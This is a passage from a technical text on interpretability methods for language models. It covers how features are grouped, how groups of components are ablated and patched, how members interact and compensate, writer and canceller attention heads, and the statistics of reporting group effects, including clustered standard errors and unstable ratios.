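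A single shared direction was very rare. The four tasks and three autoencoders yielded 239 pointer-like cases (a feature selected for two tasks counts twice). Of these, 159 fitted no category in the paper's scheme, 74 had diffuse effects, three had effects that varied within a few directions, and only three had one consistent direction. Value-like features more often had effects confined to a few dimensions, with 14.0% of the ReLU features with enough data showing this pattern, 36.3% of the TopK features and 30.3% of the Matryoshka ones. But only 25 of the 10,632 value-like features with enough data had a single consistent direction.

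A pointer-like feature keeps the same function across prompts while its effect on the vocabulary changes completely. For example, a feature that helps to copy a word should promote "apple" on one prompt and "car" on another.

The contrast between the two kinds of feature calls for more caution than the general finding that effects vary with context. Hoang and colleagues selected one kind by its activity and the other by an intervention, so the difference may come partly from how the features were selected. They also studied only one model at one layer, and a large share of the features fitted none of their categories. Still, the evidence for the general finding covers both kinds of feature and all three autoencoders.

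Comparing features by a fixed direction can miss a function they share. Two features that help with copying may have unrelated decoder vectors and promote lists of words with no apparent common purpose. ADAG handles this case better because it compares output profiles within each prompt before averaging. If both features promote "apple" on the first prompt and "car" on the second, they count as similar on both.

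The late-layer feature in Haiku that is active just before "Austin" but makes "Austin" less likely is a useful test of the other rules. The probe-prompt rules would probably put a feature with that pattern of activity in the "say Austin" group, because they ignore its effect. A careful annotator, or a language model given Patel and colleagues' instructions, could catch it if "Austin" appeared in its list of suppressed tokens, but it might not appear, because such lists ignore the later layers. ADAG would separate the feature from those that promote "Austin" as long as ADAG's gradient estimate had the right sign.

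| Grouping rule | Information used | Choices left to the analyst | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | Most activating texts, promoted and suppressed tokens, position in the graph, the prompt | Which features to open, where a group ends, what to call it | Covers a small part of the graph and can miss influence from distant words |
| Language model sorting descriptions | Written descriptions, the prompt, the three most likely answers | Instructions, choice of model, how far to prune the graph | Coherent groups that hide the mechanism: on addition, 12 of 1,885 named one |
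| Fixed rules on probe prompts | Activations on four or five related prompts, layer, a list of function words | Concepts to probe, thresholds, number of roles | Token-based names split one concept into "Finn" and "uckleberry"; the rules never measure the output |
| Clustering attribution profiles | Estimated influence of each prompt token on the component, and of the component on the likely answers | Set of prompts, number of clusters, number of candidate answers | Can merge successive steps, as in "Dallas Texas" |
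| Clustering by co-activation or decoder direction | Activations over many texts, or decoder vectors | Collection of texts, measure of similarity, number of clusters | Ignores how later layers change a feature's effect |

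## Intervening on a whole group

A grouping rule gives the researcher a fixed list of features. To measure their combined effect, the researcher changes all of them in the same run of the model and compares the readout with that of an unaltered run. The size of the effect, and sometimes its sign, depends on what replaces the features' original activations and on how the rest of the network responds.

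### Choosing the replacement

Zero ablation measures how the model performs without anything the group contributes. Zero is a natural reference for a learned feature, which is inactive on most text. It is less natural for an attention head or a neuron, because many of these have a similar output on almost every prompt, and later layers normally receive that constant part. Zero ablation removes the constant part along with whatever was specific to the prompt.

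Mean ablation replaces each member's activation with its average over a reference set of prompts. This keeps the part of the activation that is constant across those prompts, so the measured effect reflects only how the current prompt differs from their average. The result therefore depends on the reference set. For example, averaging over questions about capitals keeps the information that the question is about a capital, while averaging over web pages mostly removes it.

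Resampling and patching both use the activation from a real prompt. The researcher picks that prompt at random for resampling and deliberately for patching. If the researcher patches from the Oakland version of the Dallas prompt, everything the two prompts share stays the same, so any effect must come from the difference between the cities.

Scaling multiplies the members' activations by a constant. Multiplying by 0 is the same as zero ablation. Multiplying by 2 tests whether more of the same signal pushes the output further, though it may not if the model is already nearly certain. Patel and colleagues found that the correct answer became less likely at 0 and more likely at 2. Together, these results are stronger evidence than either alone, because merely damaging the network would be unlikely to make the correct answer more likely at 2.

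These operations can differ more than their names suggest. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, gave four language models pairs of statements that differ only in one fact, so that one is true and the other false. In each model they found one or two neurons that carry more than half of the true-or-false verdict. They express any replacement value v for such a neuron as a dose:

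dose = 2(m − v) / Δ

Here m is the midpoint between the neuron's activations on the two statements, and Δ is its activation on the opposite statement minus its activation on the current one. A dose of +1 leaves the neuron at its normal value, 0 sets it to the midpoint, and −1 sets it to its value on the opposite statement.

In an illustrative example, a neuron has an activation of 5 on the true statement and 3 on the false one, so m is 4 and Δ is −2. Patching from the false statement gives a dose of −1. Zero ablation gives −4, far beyond what the false statement would produce. If the average over the whole dataset is 4.2, mean ablation gives 0.2, which is close to neutral. But on a pair with activations of 4.1 and 3.9, the same average gives a dose of +2, so ablating the neuron strengthens its signal. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that with zero, mean and resample ablation, the dose depends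 on the data and differs for every pair. A reported effect therefore needs the name of the operation next to it, and a finding that holds under only one operation is weaker than it looks.

### The capitals question with groups removed

Arora and colleagues ran their cluster ablations on the Dallas question and two others about capitals. The table shows the most informative results, with each question labeled by its correct answer.

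| Correct answer | Cluster set to zero | Most likely outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Austin | none | Austin 96.5% |
| Austin | "Dallas Texas" | Austin 52.7%, Oklahoma 22.1%, Atlanta 11.8% |
| Austin | "capital city first token" | Texas 93.4%, Oklahoma 3.2% |
| Austin | "capital city initiation" | Austin 87.9%, Texas 9.3% |
| Sacramento | "Los Angeles California" | Sacramento 89.1%, Los 7.3% |
| Sacramento | "capital city first token" | California 87.1%, CA 3.8% |
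| Atlanta | "Georgia Savannah" | Georgia 75.8%, Atlanta 5.5%, Columbia 4.9% |
| Atlanta | "capital city first token" | Georgia 96.5%, GA 0.8% |

The wrong answers are as useful as the falling probabilities. Without "capital city first token", the model names the right state instead of its capital on all three questions. Without "Dallas Texas", it shifts towards other southern places. Both errors fit the labels. On the Atlanta question, the model tends to be wrong even when the ablated cluster has little effect, giving "Georgia" about 63% and "Atlanta" about 34%. Removing "Georgia Savannah" makes "Atlanta" much less likely, as the label suggests, but it also makes "Georgia" more likely, which the label doesn't suggest. Recording only the probability of the correct answer would miss this increase.

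The readout also affects the apparent size of an effect. In runs where the ablation changed little, "Oklahoma" had a probability of about 0.6% and "Texas" about 1.6%. With those figures as the baseline, removing "Dallas Texas" lowers the log-probability of "Austin" by about 4.2 relative to "Oklahoma", but by only about 1.4 relative to "Texas". Both numbers correctly describe the same ablation, so a researcher who picks the alternative answer after seeing the outputs can make the group look three times as important.

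### Removing sparse autoencoder features

A researcher can set a neuron to zero directly. A sparse autoencoder feature takes more work because it exists only in the autoencoder's reconstruction, not in the model itself. The steps are:

1. Run the model up to the layer that the autoencoder covers, and record the activation h.
2. Encode h into feature activations z, and decode these into the reconstruction D(z).
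3. Save the reconstruction error, e = h − D(z).
4. Set the activations of the group's features to zero, which gives z′, and decode again.
5. Put D(z′) + e into the model in place of h, and run the remaining layers.

Since the decoder adds up feature vectors, all this amounts to subtracting the group's share from the original activation:

new activation = h − sum over the group of z_j · w_j

where w_j is the decoder vector of feature j. An empty group should then have an effect of exactly zero, which is a cheap check on the code. If the group spans several layers, the researcher repeats the steps at each layer, encoding the activation that the altered run has produced by then.

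Leaving out the error removes the group but also replaces the activation with an imperfect copy. Suppose the readout is 4.6 in the original model, 3.9 with the full reconstruction, and 3.1 with the reconstruction minus the group. Comparing 3.1 with 4.6 would attribute an effect of −1.5 to the group, but 0.7 of that drop comes from the copy. Hoang and colleagues handled this differently in their single-feature tests, running the reconstruction both with and without the feature so that the error was missing from both conditions. That comparison is also fair, but it measures the feature's effect in a slightly degraded model.

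Adding the error e back also restores any information about Texas that the autoencoder failed to capture. So if ablating the "Texas" features has no effect, the model may still be using that information.

### Patching as a test of the label

Patching can often show whether a group's label is right, because the label predicts a particular new answer. Ablation cannot show this. Suppose that a group carries the variable "the state". Replacing its activations on the Dallas prompt with those from the Oakland prompt should change the state to California and leave the rest of the Dallas prompt unchanged, so the model should answer "Sacramento". *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, calls this predicted answer the counterfactual label, meaning the output that the hypothesised algorithm would give after the same swap.

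The variable "the state" involves more features than the group "Texas" contains. On the Oakland prompt, the "Texas" features are presumably close to inactive, so patching only those would amount to ablating them. To change the state, a researcher has to patch the "California" features as well, which is why Lindsey and colleagues suppressed one group and switched on another to get "Sacramento".

Even that result fits several labels. The model would also say "Sacramento" if the patched components carried the finished answer rather than the state. The prompt "The largest city in the state containing Dallas is" can separate these two hypotheses. If the components patched in from the Oakland prompt carry the state, the model should say "Los Angeles", but if they carry the answer, it should still say "Sacramento". Another check is to patch in activations from a prompt about Houston. Because Houston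 is also in Texas, patching a group that carries only the state should leave the answer unchanged, whatever the question.

Causal abstraction is the formal version of this test. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger et al., 2023) starts from two causal models. The low-level model is the network, with its thousands of components. The high-level model is the hypothesis, which here has three variables: city, state and capital. An alignment assigns to each high-level variable X a cluster of components, Π_X, and a function, π_X, that translates the cluster's activations into a value of X. For example, one pattern of activity in the state cluster might translate to "California". Components outside every cluster go into a leftover set, which the high-level model ignores.

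The hypothesis is a constructive abstraction of the network if it makes no difference whether one intervenes first or translates first:

translate(network with Π_X set to i) = hypothesis with X set to π_X(i)

This must hold for every input and for every intervention on the clusters. A single swap with the wrong outcome violates this condition, as a worked counterexample in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) illustrates. In practice researchers use a graded version, which *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes as the proportion of swaps for which the network's output matches the hypothesis's prediction. That proportion depends on which swaps are tested. Almost any alignment would score high on a test set full of pairs like Dallas and Houston, because swapping them doesn't change the predicted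 answer.

### Joint effect, member effects and interaction

Let R be the readout on an unaltered run. For a group G, and with every difference averaged over prompts:

joint effect: J(G) = R with all of G ablated − R

member effect: M(i) = R with only member i ablated − R

interaction: I(G) = J(G) − sum of M(i) over all members

The interaction is zero if the members' effects simply add up. Four made-up groups of two members show how the quantities can come apart.

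| Relation between the members | M(1) | M(2) | J(G) | I(G) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | −1 | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| Either one is enough | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Each needs the other | −2 | −2 | −2 | +2 |
| Opposed | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, a researcher who tests the members one at a time would discard both. In the third row, adding the member effects would give twice the group's actual effect. The last row is the easiest to overlook because the interaction is zero and the group appears to have no effect, even though it has two members with strong effects that cancel.

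For larger groups the interaction is itself a sum. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that the effect of patching a group equals the individual effects plus one term for every subset of two or more members. A group of 21 has over two million such subsets, so nobody measures them all. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, describe a shortcut for when the researcher wants to know how one component u depends on a set S:

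M(u after removing S) − M(u) = J(S and u together) − J(S) − M(u)

This difference includes every interaction term that links u to S, whether pairwise or higher-order. Measuring it takes only four conditions: nothing removed, u removed, S removed, and both removed.

Interactions also explain why the direction of a patch matters. A researcher can put an activation from an altered prompt into a normal run, or one from the normal prompt into an altered run. Vaidyanathan and colleagues did both for all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, the task with Mary and John. Their normal prompts repeated a name, and their altered prompts did not. Layer 9 head 9 copies the correct name to the output. Replacing its activation in a normal run with the altered one lowered the readout by only 0.29, because other parts of the network could largely make up for the loss. Restoring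 its normal activation in an altered run raised the readout by 2.58. Heads that detect the repeated name showed the reverse pattern. Restoring them alone had almost no effect, since the heads that would use their signal were still processing the altered prompt.

The two patching directions ranked the heads of GPT-2 small in nearly the same order when the prompts differed by a single word, as in a subject-verb agreement task (rank correlation 0.996). The correlation was 0.51 with the prompts that had no repeated name, and it fell to 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. So two studies that patch in different directions can disagree about which components matter without either being wrong.

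### Redundant members and outside compensation

*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) measures redundancy within a group in models that answer questions about images that conflict with what they learned in training. In Qwen-VL 7B, the group consists of 21 attention heads that promote the answer from prior knowledge. In 85.5% of the examples where ablating all 21 changed the model's answer, no single head changed it when ablated alone. In PaliGemma 3B the figure was 35.3%, and one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect. In both models, removing a single head still shifted the margin between the answers by 0.2 to 1.7 points. Counting changed answers misses effects too small to change the answer, so a continuous readout is better for measuring the effects of individual members.

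Components outside the group can also make up for its loss. Gong and colleagues studied this in GPT-2 small, where the 2022 study of indirect object identification had found three main name-copying heads and eight backups. Removing the three main heads lowered the margin between the correct and the competing name only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution to the correct name rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When they removed the main heads and the backups together, the damage was 1.9 times the sum of the individual effects.

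They then checked that the backups' response was preserving the answer. They removed the main heads again, but froze the backups at their outputs from the intact model so that they could not respond. The margin fell by a further 0.57. Freezing suspected backups is a practical addition to any group ablation, because subtracting the ordinary drop from the drop with the backups frozen estimates how much they compensated in the ordinary ablation.

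Finding the backups is harder. Gong and colleagues rank components by how much the effect of ablating them grows once the main heads are removed. On this well-studied circuit, the ranking identified the known backups with a score of 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Across twelve tests on four kinds of mechanism, the ranking agreed with measured compensation in eleven, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. The method is useful for proposing candidates, but each candidate still needs the freezing test.

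Researchers disagree about what compensation is. On the usual account, a dormant component wakes up when the main one fails. Ahmad and colleagues argue that nothing wakes up. In their view the compensating component was already pushing against the main signal in the intact model, in proportion to its strength, so removing the signal removes the opposition as well. They write the component's contribution as

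contribution = baseline + slope × dose

and call it a counterweight if the slope is negative. A component that switches on at some level of damage would give a flat line followed by a rise. For 68 of the 81 neurons and other directions they tested, they instead found a slope clearly different from zero, negative in 52 cases. Straight lines fitted at three doses predicted two intermediate doses fairly well.

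The evidence comes from one true-or-false task, stays within the range of natural activations, and covers only components that the researchers had selected because their weights visibly favoured or suppressed words for truth and falsity. Other results suggest that both accounts describe real effects. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports that as ten retrieval heads were removed one by one from Pythia-410M, backup heads responded more strongly and the heads that suppress copying gradually stopped suppressing it. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also found a mixture. Three of the documented backup heads in GPT-2 small had about the same effect with or without the main heads, while the effect of a fourth rose from 0.05 to 0.31 without them. Another head went from harming the correct answer by 0.36 to helping it by 0.24.

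Under either account, a joint effect depends on what else is in the network, and removing more of the network can do less harm. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched the 26 heads of the known circuit, the readout fell by 4.75, but when they patched all 144 heads, it fell by only 3.68. The heads outside the circuit favoured the correct name by 1.44 while the circuit was intact, but favoured the wrong one by 1.08 once it was patched. Patching everything did less harm than patching the circuit on 860 of 1,000 pairs, so a few odd prompts don't explain the result.

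### Writers and cancellers

The clearest case of opposing members is in Han-yu Wang's *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026). Function-vector heads are attention heads whose outputs carry the task that a model has inferred from examples in its prompt. Adding their combined output to a prompt without examples can make the model do the task. Wang asked whether all of these heads help the model do it.

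The models were the 410-million, 1-billion and 1.4-billion-parameter versions of Pythia, an open family of language models. Each prompt contained four pairs of digits from 0 to 7, each labeled A or B, and a fifth pair for the model to label. Under the rule "A if the sum is greater than 7", 3 and 5 get an A, and 1 and 2 get a B. In the hierarchical family of rules, the label depends on whether the first digit exceeds 3, the second exceeds 3, the sum exceeds 7, or the digits are equal. In the modular family, it depends on whether the sum is divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7. The two families and three models make six settings. The readout is the usual contrast between the correct label and the other, in nats (natural-log units).

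For each setting Wang used three sets of prompts:

1. On 192 discovery prompts, Wang estimated how far each head's output pointed towards the correct label, and subtracted the average after shuffling the example labels. Heads that passed a significance test went onto a shortlist, together with those that had the largest unadjusted estimates. The lists had 20 to 30 heads.
2. On 200 validation pairs, the query stayed the same while the rule in the examples changed. Wang intervened on one head's direct path to the output and calculated how much of the difference between the two readouts it accounted for. Only pairs where that difference exceeded 0.5 nats counted, which left 96 to 121 per setting.
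3. On 500 held-out prompts, Wang ablated the resulting groups without changing their membership, so these prompts had no part in choosing the heads.

A head gets a role only if its effect passes a significance test that limits the expected share of false discoveries to 10%. A head that passes is a writer, meaning it supports the correct label, if its average share of the difference is at least +0.05. It is a canceller, meaning it suppresses that label, if the share is −0.05 or lower. Across the six settings, there were 54 writers and 27 cancellers, counting a head twice if it qualified in both rule families.

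The next table shows the effects of zero ablation on the held-out prompts. The interaction, calculated here from Wang's figures, is the joint effect minus the sum of the two separate effects, so it treats each population as one unit.

| Setting | Writers / cancellers | Writers removed | Cancellers removed | Both removed | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical, 410M | 8 / 6 | −0.248 | +0.288 | +0.002 | −0.038 |
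| Hierarchical, 1B | 9 / 4 | −0.558 | +0.160 | −0.430 | −0.032 |
| Hierarchical, 1.4B | 10 / 4 | −0.321 | +0.150 | −0.128 | +0.043 |
| Modular, 410M | 8 / 3 | −0.391 | +0.165 | −0.144 | +0.082 |
| Modular, 1B | 8 / 6 | −0.993 | +0.206 | −0.784 | +0.003 |
| Modular, 1.4B | 11 / 4 | −0.486 | +0.130 | −0.375 | −0.019 |

In every setting, the effects had the signs expected from the heads' roles. In the first row, removing the writers multiplies the odds of the correct label by about 0.78, and removing the cancellers multiplies them by about 1.33. The separate effects add up to +0.04, and the measured joint effect is +0.002. Someone who had ablated all 14 heads as a single "function-vector" group would have reported that the group had no effect. The interaction is also close to zero, so it would not have revealed the opposing effects either.

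That near-perfect cancellation is partly luck, since the joint effect was between −0.05 and −0.07 on five other random selections of prompts. It also depends on the type of intervention. When Wang replaced the heads' outputs with their averages (mean ablation), the separate effects in this setting were −0.34 and +0.29, which sum to −0.05, but the joint effect was −0.17. Under mean ablation, the separate effects kept their signs in all six settings, but their sums no longer matched the joint effects as closely. In the hierarchical setting with the 1B model, they sum to −0.17, while the joint effect was −0.34.

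Wang also counted correct answers under zero ablation.

| Setting | Unaltered | Writers removed | Cancellers removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical, 410M | 54.6% | 49.4% | 61.4% | 57.6% |
| Hierarchical, 1B | 57.6% | 41.6% | 60.0% | 45.6% |
| Hierarchical, 1.4B | 60.8% | 53.6% | 65.4% | 60.4% |
| Modular, 410M | 55.6% | 54.8% | 59.0% | 64.0% |
| Modular, 1B | 54.6% | 31.2% | 58.2% | 38.6% |
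| Modular, 1.4B | 56.2% | 55.6% | 59.8% | 50.4% |

Removing the cancellers raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in all six settings. The joint ablation that barely changed the average readout raised accuracy by 3 points. In the modular setting with the 410M model, the readout fell by 0.14 nats while accuracy rose by 8.4 points. The two measures can differ because a small shift can change the answer on a prompt where the labels are nearly tied, while a large shift on another prompt can change only the model's confidence.

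The accuracy gains should be treated with some caution because these models are poor at the task. If digits and rules are drawn uniformly, "the rule is not satisfied" is correct about 61% of the time for the hierarchical rules and 71% for the modular ones. A model that always gave that label would do at least as well as every unaltered model in the table. An ablation could therefore raise accuracy simply by making the model choose the more common label more often. Replacing the writers with their averages raised accuracy in the modular settings by 4.0 to 8.8 points, even though it lowered the readout. Separate accuracies for the two labels would show whether this shift explains the gains. The evidence for the roles themselves is stronger, because the validation pairs change the rule while keeping the query fixed, so a constant preference for one label would cancel out.

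Ranking heads by the absolute size of their effect would not have revealed the two populations, and it produced groups with nearly opposite roles depending on the task. Wang took the 20 heads with the largest mean-ablation effects in each setting. For the hierarchical rules, these included 9 of the 14 cancellers and only 1 of the 27 writers. For the modular rules, they included 16 of 27 writers and 1 of 13 cancellers.

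A head's role can also change with the task. The populations kept their opposing effects when Wang applied the groups from one rule family to the other. Wang then tested the 410M groups on word tasks, measuring the score of the correct word. On country capitals, removing either group of cancellers still raised that score, by 0.14 and 0.23. On antonyms, removing the cancellers from the hierarchical rules lowered it by 1.56, so on that task the group was supporting the answer. Removing the strongest individual canceller in the 410M model, layer 11 head 4, also lowered the score on antonyms, but only by 0.07, and had almost no effect on capitals. The score of a single word is a weaker readout than a contrast between two answers, because an ablation can lower many words' scores at once. A drop of 1.56 is still hard to reconcile with a fixed role, so the label "canceller" is safe only for the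 task on which Wang assigned it.

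## Summarising a group's effect with means and variances

Ablating a whole group gives one joint effect per prompt, and ablating its members separately gives one member effect per feature per prompt. Papers usually condense these effects into a single number called the group's effect. At least three different averages have that name, and one can be several times as large as another on the same data.

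### Three averages

Write J_p for the joint effect on prompt p, and M_ip for the member effect of feature i on that prompt. With n prompts and k features, the averages are:

mean joint effect = sum of J_p over prompts / n

mean member effect = sum of M_ip over features and prompts / (n × k)

sum of member effects = sum of M_ip over features and prompts / n

The mean joint effect measures what the group does as a whole. The mean member effect is the average effect of ablating one feature alone. The sum of member effects is k times as large, and this sum equals the mean joint effect only if the interaction is zero.

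An average also needs a measure of spread, and papers use two. The standard deviation measures how much the individual values differ. The standard error estimates how far the average would typically move if the researcher repeated the study on a new sample. For n independent values,

standard error = standard deviation / √n

so using four times as many prompts halves the standard error but leaves the standard deviation about the same. An entry such as "−0.15 ± 0.07" is ambiguous unless the paper states which of the two it gives.

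| Average | Its standard deviation describes | Its standard error describes |
|---|---|---|
| Mean joint effect | How much the group's effect varies from prompt to prompt | How far the average would move with new prompts |
| Mean member effect | How much the features differ from each other | How far the average would move with new features |
| Sum of member effects | How much the sum varies from prompt to prompt | How far the average would move with new prompts |

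The standard error over features often has no clear meaning. If the "Texas" group has 21 features and the researcher ablates all 21, they are the whole group, not a sample from a larger one. The standard deviation over features is still useful, because a large value suggests that the members do different things.

The mean member effect also depends on how many idle features the group contains. If a researcher adds seven features with no effect to a group of three, the mean falls to three tenths of its former value, while the joint effect stays the same. The mean is therefore a poor basis for comparing a human grouping of a handful of features with an automatic grouping of a hundred.

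### A worked example

Suppose a group has three features, A, B and C, and a researcher ablates them separately and together on four prompts. The numbers in this table are invented, and the effects are in nats.

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | −0.4 | −0.2 | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.30 |
| B alone | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.20 |
| C alone | +0.5 | +0.3 | +0.4 | +0.4 | +0.40 |
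| Sum of member effects | 0.0 | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.10 |
| Joint effect | −0.10 | −0.25 | −0.15 | −0.10 | −0.15 |
| Interaction | −0.10 | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0.00 | −0.05 |

The mean member effect is (−0.30 − 0.20 + 0.40) / 3, or about −0.03. The standard deviation of the three feature averages is 0.38, more than ten times the size of the mean.

The squared distances of the 12 member effects from their overall mean add up to 1.207. Replacing each effect with its feature's average reduces this sum to 1.147, so about 95% of the variation is between features. The remaining 5% comes from the same feature having different effects on different prompts.

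The mean joint effect is −0.15. Its standard deviation across prompts is 0.071, and dividing by √4 gives a standard error of 0.035. The interaction is −0.15 − (−0.10) = −0.05.

The mean of −0.03 understates how much these features matter. Each has an average effect of at least 0.2 nats in magnitude, but C works against the other two. Their joint effect supports the correct answer and is about five times as large as the mean. Multiplying the mean by three does not give the joint effect either, because that leaves out the interaction.

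The same mean can also have very different standard errors. The standard error of −0.03 is 0.014 when calculated over the four prompt averages, 0.22 over the three features, and 0.096 if the researcher treats all 12 numbers as independent. The mean would look clearly negative with the first standard error but like noise with the second.

Four prompts are too few for firm conclusions. With a sample this small, a 95% interval extends 3.18 standard errors on either side of the mean, rather than the usual 1.96. The interval for the joint effect runs from −0.26 to −0.04, so there is fair evidence that the group supports the answer. The interval for the interaction, whose standard error is 0.020, runs from −0.11 to +0.01 and so includes zero.

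### Paired differences and the bootstrap

These calculations use the difference on each prompt, not the average readout with the group minus the average readout without it. Both routes give the same mean, but the first gives a much smaller standard error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a guide to the statistics of language model tests, gives the relation for two conditions run on the same questions:

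SE of the difference = √(SE_1² + SE_2² − 2 × SE_1 × SE_2 × correlation)

Suppose the readout has a standard error of 0.20 both before and after an ablation, mostly because some prompts are easier than others, and the two readouts have a correlation of 0.98. The standard error of the difference is 0.04 if we pair the readouts by prompt and 0.28 if we ignore the pairing.

The paired bootstrap is a way to get an interval without a formula:

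1. For each prompt, keep the unaltered readout and all the ablated readouts together as one record.
2. Draw as many records as there are prompts, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
3. Calculate the summary from this new sample.
4. Repeat thousands of times and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the results.

Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a plain mean over many questions, where the formula works just as well. It is more useful for medians, ratios and interactions, but useless for the worked example because four prompts allow only 35 different resamples.

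Wang resampled 500 held-out prompts 10,000 times to estimate intervals for the effects of removing the writer and canceller heads. In the smallest model, on the hierarchical rules, the 95% interval was −0.323 to −0.175 for removing the writers, +0.200 to +0.376 for the cancellers, and −0.068 to +0.071 for both together. The interval for the joint effect rules out a large net effect but not a small one, and on one of five other selections of prompts it excluded zero (−0.141 to −0.006). A reader cannot combine the three intervals into one for the interaction, because all three come from the same prompts. The interaction has to be calculated within each resample, which is why the first step keeps a prompt's readouts together.

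### Choosing the unit

Miller treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a larger, unseen population. In an ablation study, researchers could choose among several such populations, and a standard error applies to only one of them.

| Unit of analysis | What the interval supports a claim about |
|---|---|
| Prompt | New prompts with the same templates and the same kinds of entity |
| Template | Other ways of wording the question |
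| Entity | Other cities, states or people |
| Feature | Other features from the same dictionary |
| Training seed | Other dictionaries trained in the same way |

An interval can be too narrow when a researcher makes a claim about one unit, such as templates, but counts another, such as prompts. Suppose that 500 prompts come from five templates with 100 cities in each. If the "Texas" group has a larger effect in some templates than in others, prompts from the same template will have similar effects, and a sixth template could give a result well outside an interval that treats all 500 prompts as independent. Wang's prompts are also grouped this way. Each family has only four rules, so the intervals apply to new prompts that use those rules but not to prompts that use a fifth.

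Clustered standard errors are the usual remedy. In Miller's version,

SE_clustered² = SE² + (1/n²) × sum of (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄)

where s_i is the value on question i, s̄ is the mean, and the sum covers all ordered pairs of different questions in the same cluster. If questions in a cluster tend to lie on the same side of the mean, the products are positive and the error grows. If they are unrelated, the products roughly cancel. On real results from Anthropic models, the clustered error was 3.05 times the ordinary one for a reading test that asks several questions about each passage, and 1.88 times for a set of mathematics questions translated into several languages. For another reading test it was only 1.10 times, so the size of the correction is hard to guess in advance.

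In the worked example, suppose that prompts 1 and 4 share one template and prompts 2 and 3 share another. The template averages of the joint effect are then −0.10 and −0.20. The mean is still −0.15, but the standard error over templates is 0.05 instead of 0.035. With only two values, the 95% interval is very wide, from about −0.79 to +0.49. The results therefore give almost no evidence about other wordings, even though the four prompts gave fair evidence about more prompts of the same kind.

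Paraphrases of the same question are not independent, so *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions with all their paraphrases. It also cites a 2026 finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small, so the correct intervals would be 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluations, offers a bootstrap that resamples whole clusters, such as a question and its paraphrases.

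The main alternative to the clustered formula is a mixed-effects model, which gives each template its own random offset and estimates how much the offsets vary. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) explains that the two methods lead to the same correction when the model's assumptions hold. The simplest version of the model assumes that prompts are equally similar within every cluster. If some templates produce nearly identical prompts and others produce very different ones, the clustered formula is safer.

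### Why 2,450 pairs are not 2,450 observations

Clusters are harder to handle when they overlap. Birardi and Paulo tried to redirect Gemma-2-2B from each US state's capital to every other state's capital. The swap succeeded on 72.8% of the 2,450 ordered pairs (50 × 49). If the pairs were independent, the standard error would be 0.9 percentage points and the 95% interval would be about 71% to 75%.

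But each state appears in 98 pairs, and the swap from Ohio to Texas shares a state with 193 others. Whatever makes Texas an easy or difficult target affects all 49 swaps that target it. Birardi and Paulo observed that Nevada, Maine, New Hampshire, Vermont and Alaska hardly work as targets, probably because the model gives their capitals a low probability to begin with. Those five states are the target in 245 pairs. If nearly all of these failed, they would account for more than a third of the roughly 670 failures.

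At the extreme, if only the target mattered, there would be 50 independent observations instead of 2,450. The standard error would be 6.3 points and the interval about 60% to 85%. The correct interval probably lies between this one and the one that treats all 2,450 observations as independent. The published table gives the success rates without intervals.

Political scientists have the same problem with pairs of countries. Aronow, Samii and Assenova (2013), in *Cluster-Robust Variance Estimation for Dyadic Data*, give the example of a change of leadership in one country, which can affect its relations with every other country at once. Their correction works for regressions in general. For a simple success rate over D pairs, it becomes

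SE = (1/D) × √(sum of e_d × e_d′)

where e_d is the result for pair d (1 or 0) minus the overall rate, and the sum covers every combination of two pairs that share a state, including each pair with itself. A researcher can calculate it with ordinary clustering software, by clustering on each state in turn and subtracting what this counts more than once.

In simulations with 20 to 150 units, Aronow and colleagues found that standard errors which ignored the sharing were far too small. Corrected standard errors were reliable with at least about 50 to 100 units. The 50 states in Birardi and Paulo's study only just meet that condition, and the other three subject areas, with 10 or 12 entities each, fall well short. For those three areas, showing the result for every target separately would be more informative.

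For a claim about US states in this one sentence, the 72.8% has no sampling error, because the 50 states are all there are. It needs a standard error when the states stand in for something larger, such as places in general or factual recall in general, and most readers will take the result that way.

### Ratios with small denominators

Researchers often divide an effect by a reference value so that they can say, for example, that a group accounts for 40% of the model's preference for the correct answer. The result is easy to read but can be very unstable. Suppose the unaltered readout on three prompts is 4.0, 2.0 and 0.1, and the readout with everything outside the group ablated is 2.0, 1.0 and 0.4. The shares recovered are 50%, 50% and 400%, which average 167%. Dividing the average readouts instead gives 1.13 / 2.03, or 56%. The whole difference comes from the third prompt, on which the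 model had almost no preference.

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) examined this kind of percentage for the best-known circuits, including the one for indirect object identification. The score depended on whether one averages before or after dividing. Scores for individual prompts also varied widely, with some extreme outliers, so a circuit can match the full model on average and still fail on many prompts.

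Even a ratio of averages can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a score of 3.48 for one circuit in a small Pythia model, on sentences that invite an initial misreading. On its own, the circuit produced about 3.5 times the full model's contrast. The components outside the circuit could have been opposing it, or the full model's contrast could have been small. The ratio cannot distinguish these explanations, but reporting the circuit's contrast and the full model's contrast side by side would.

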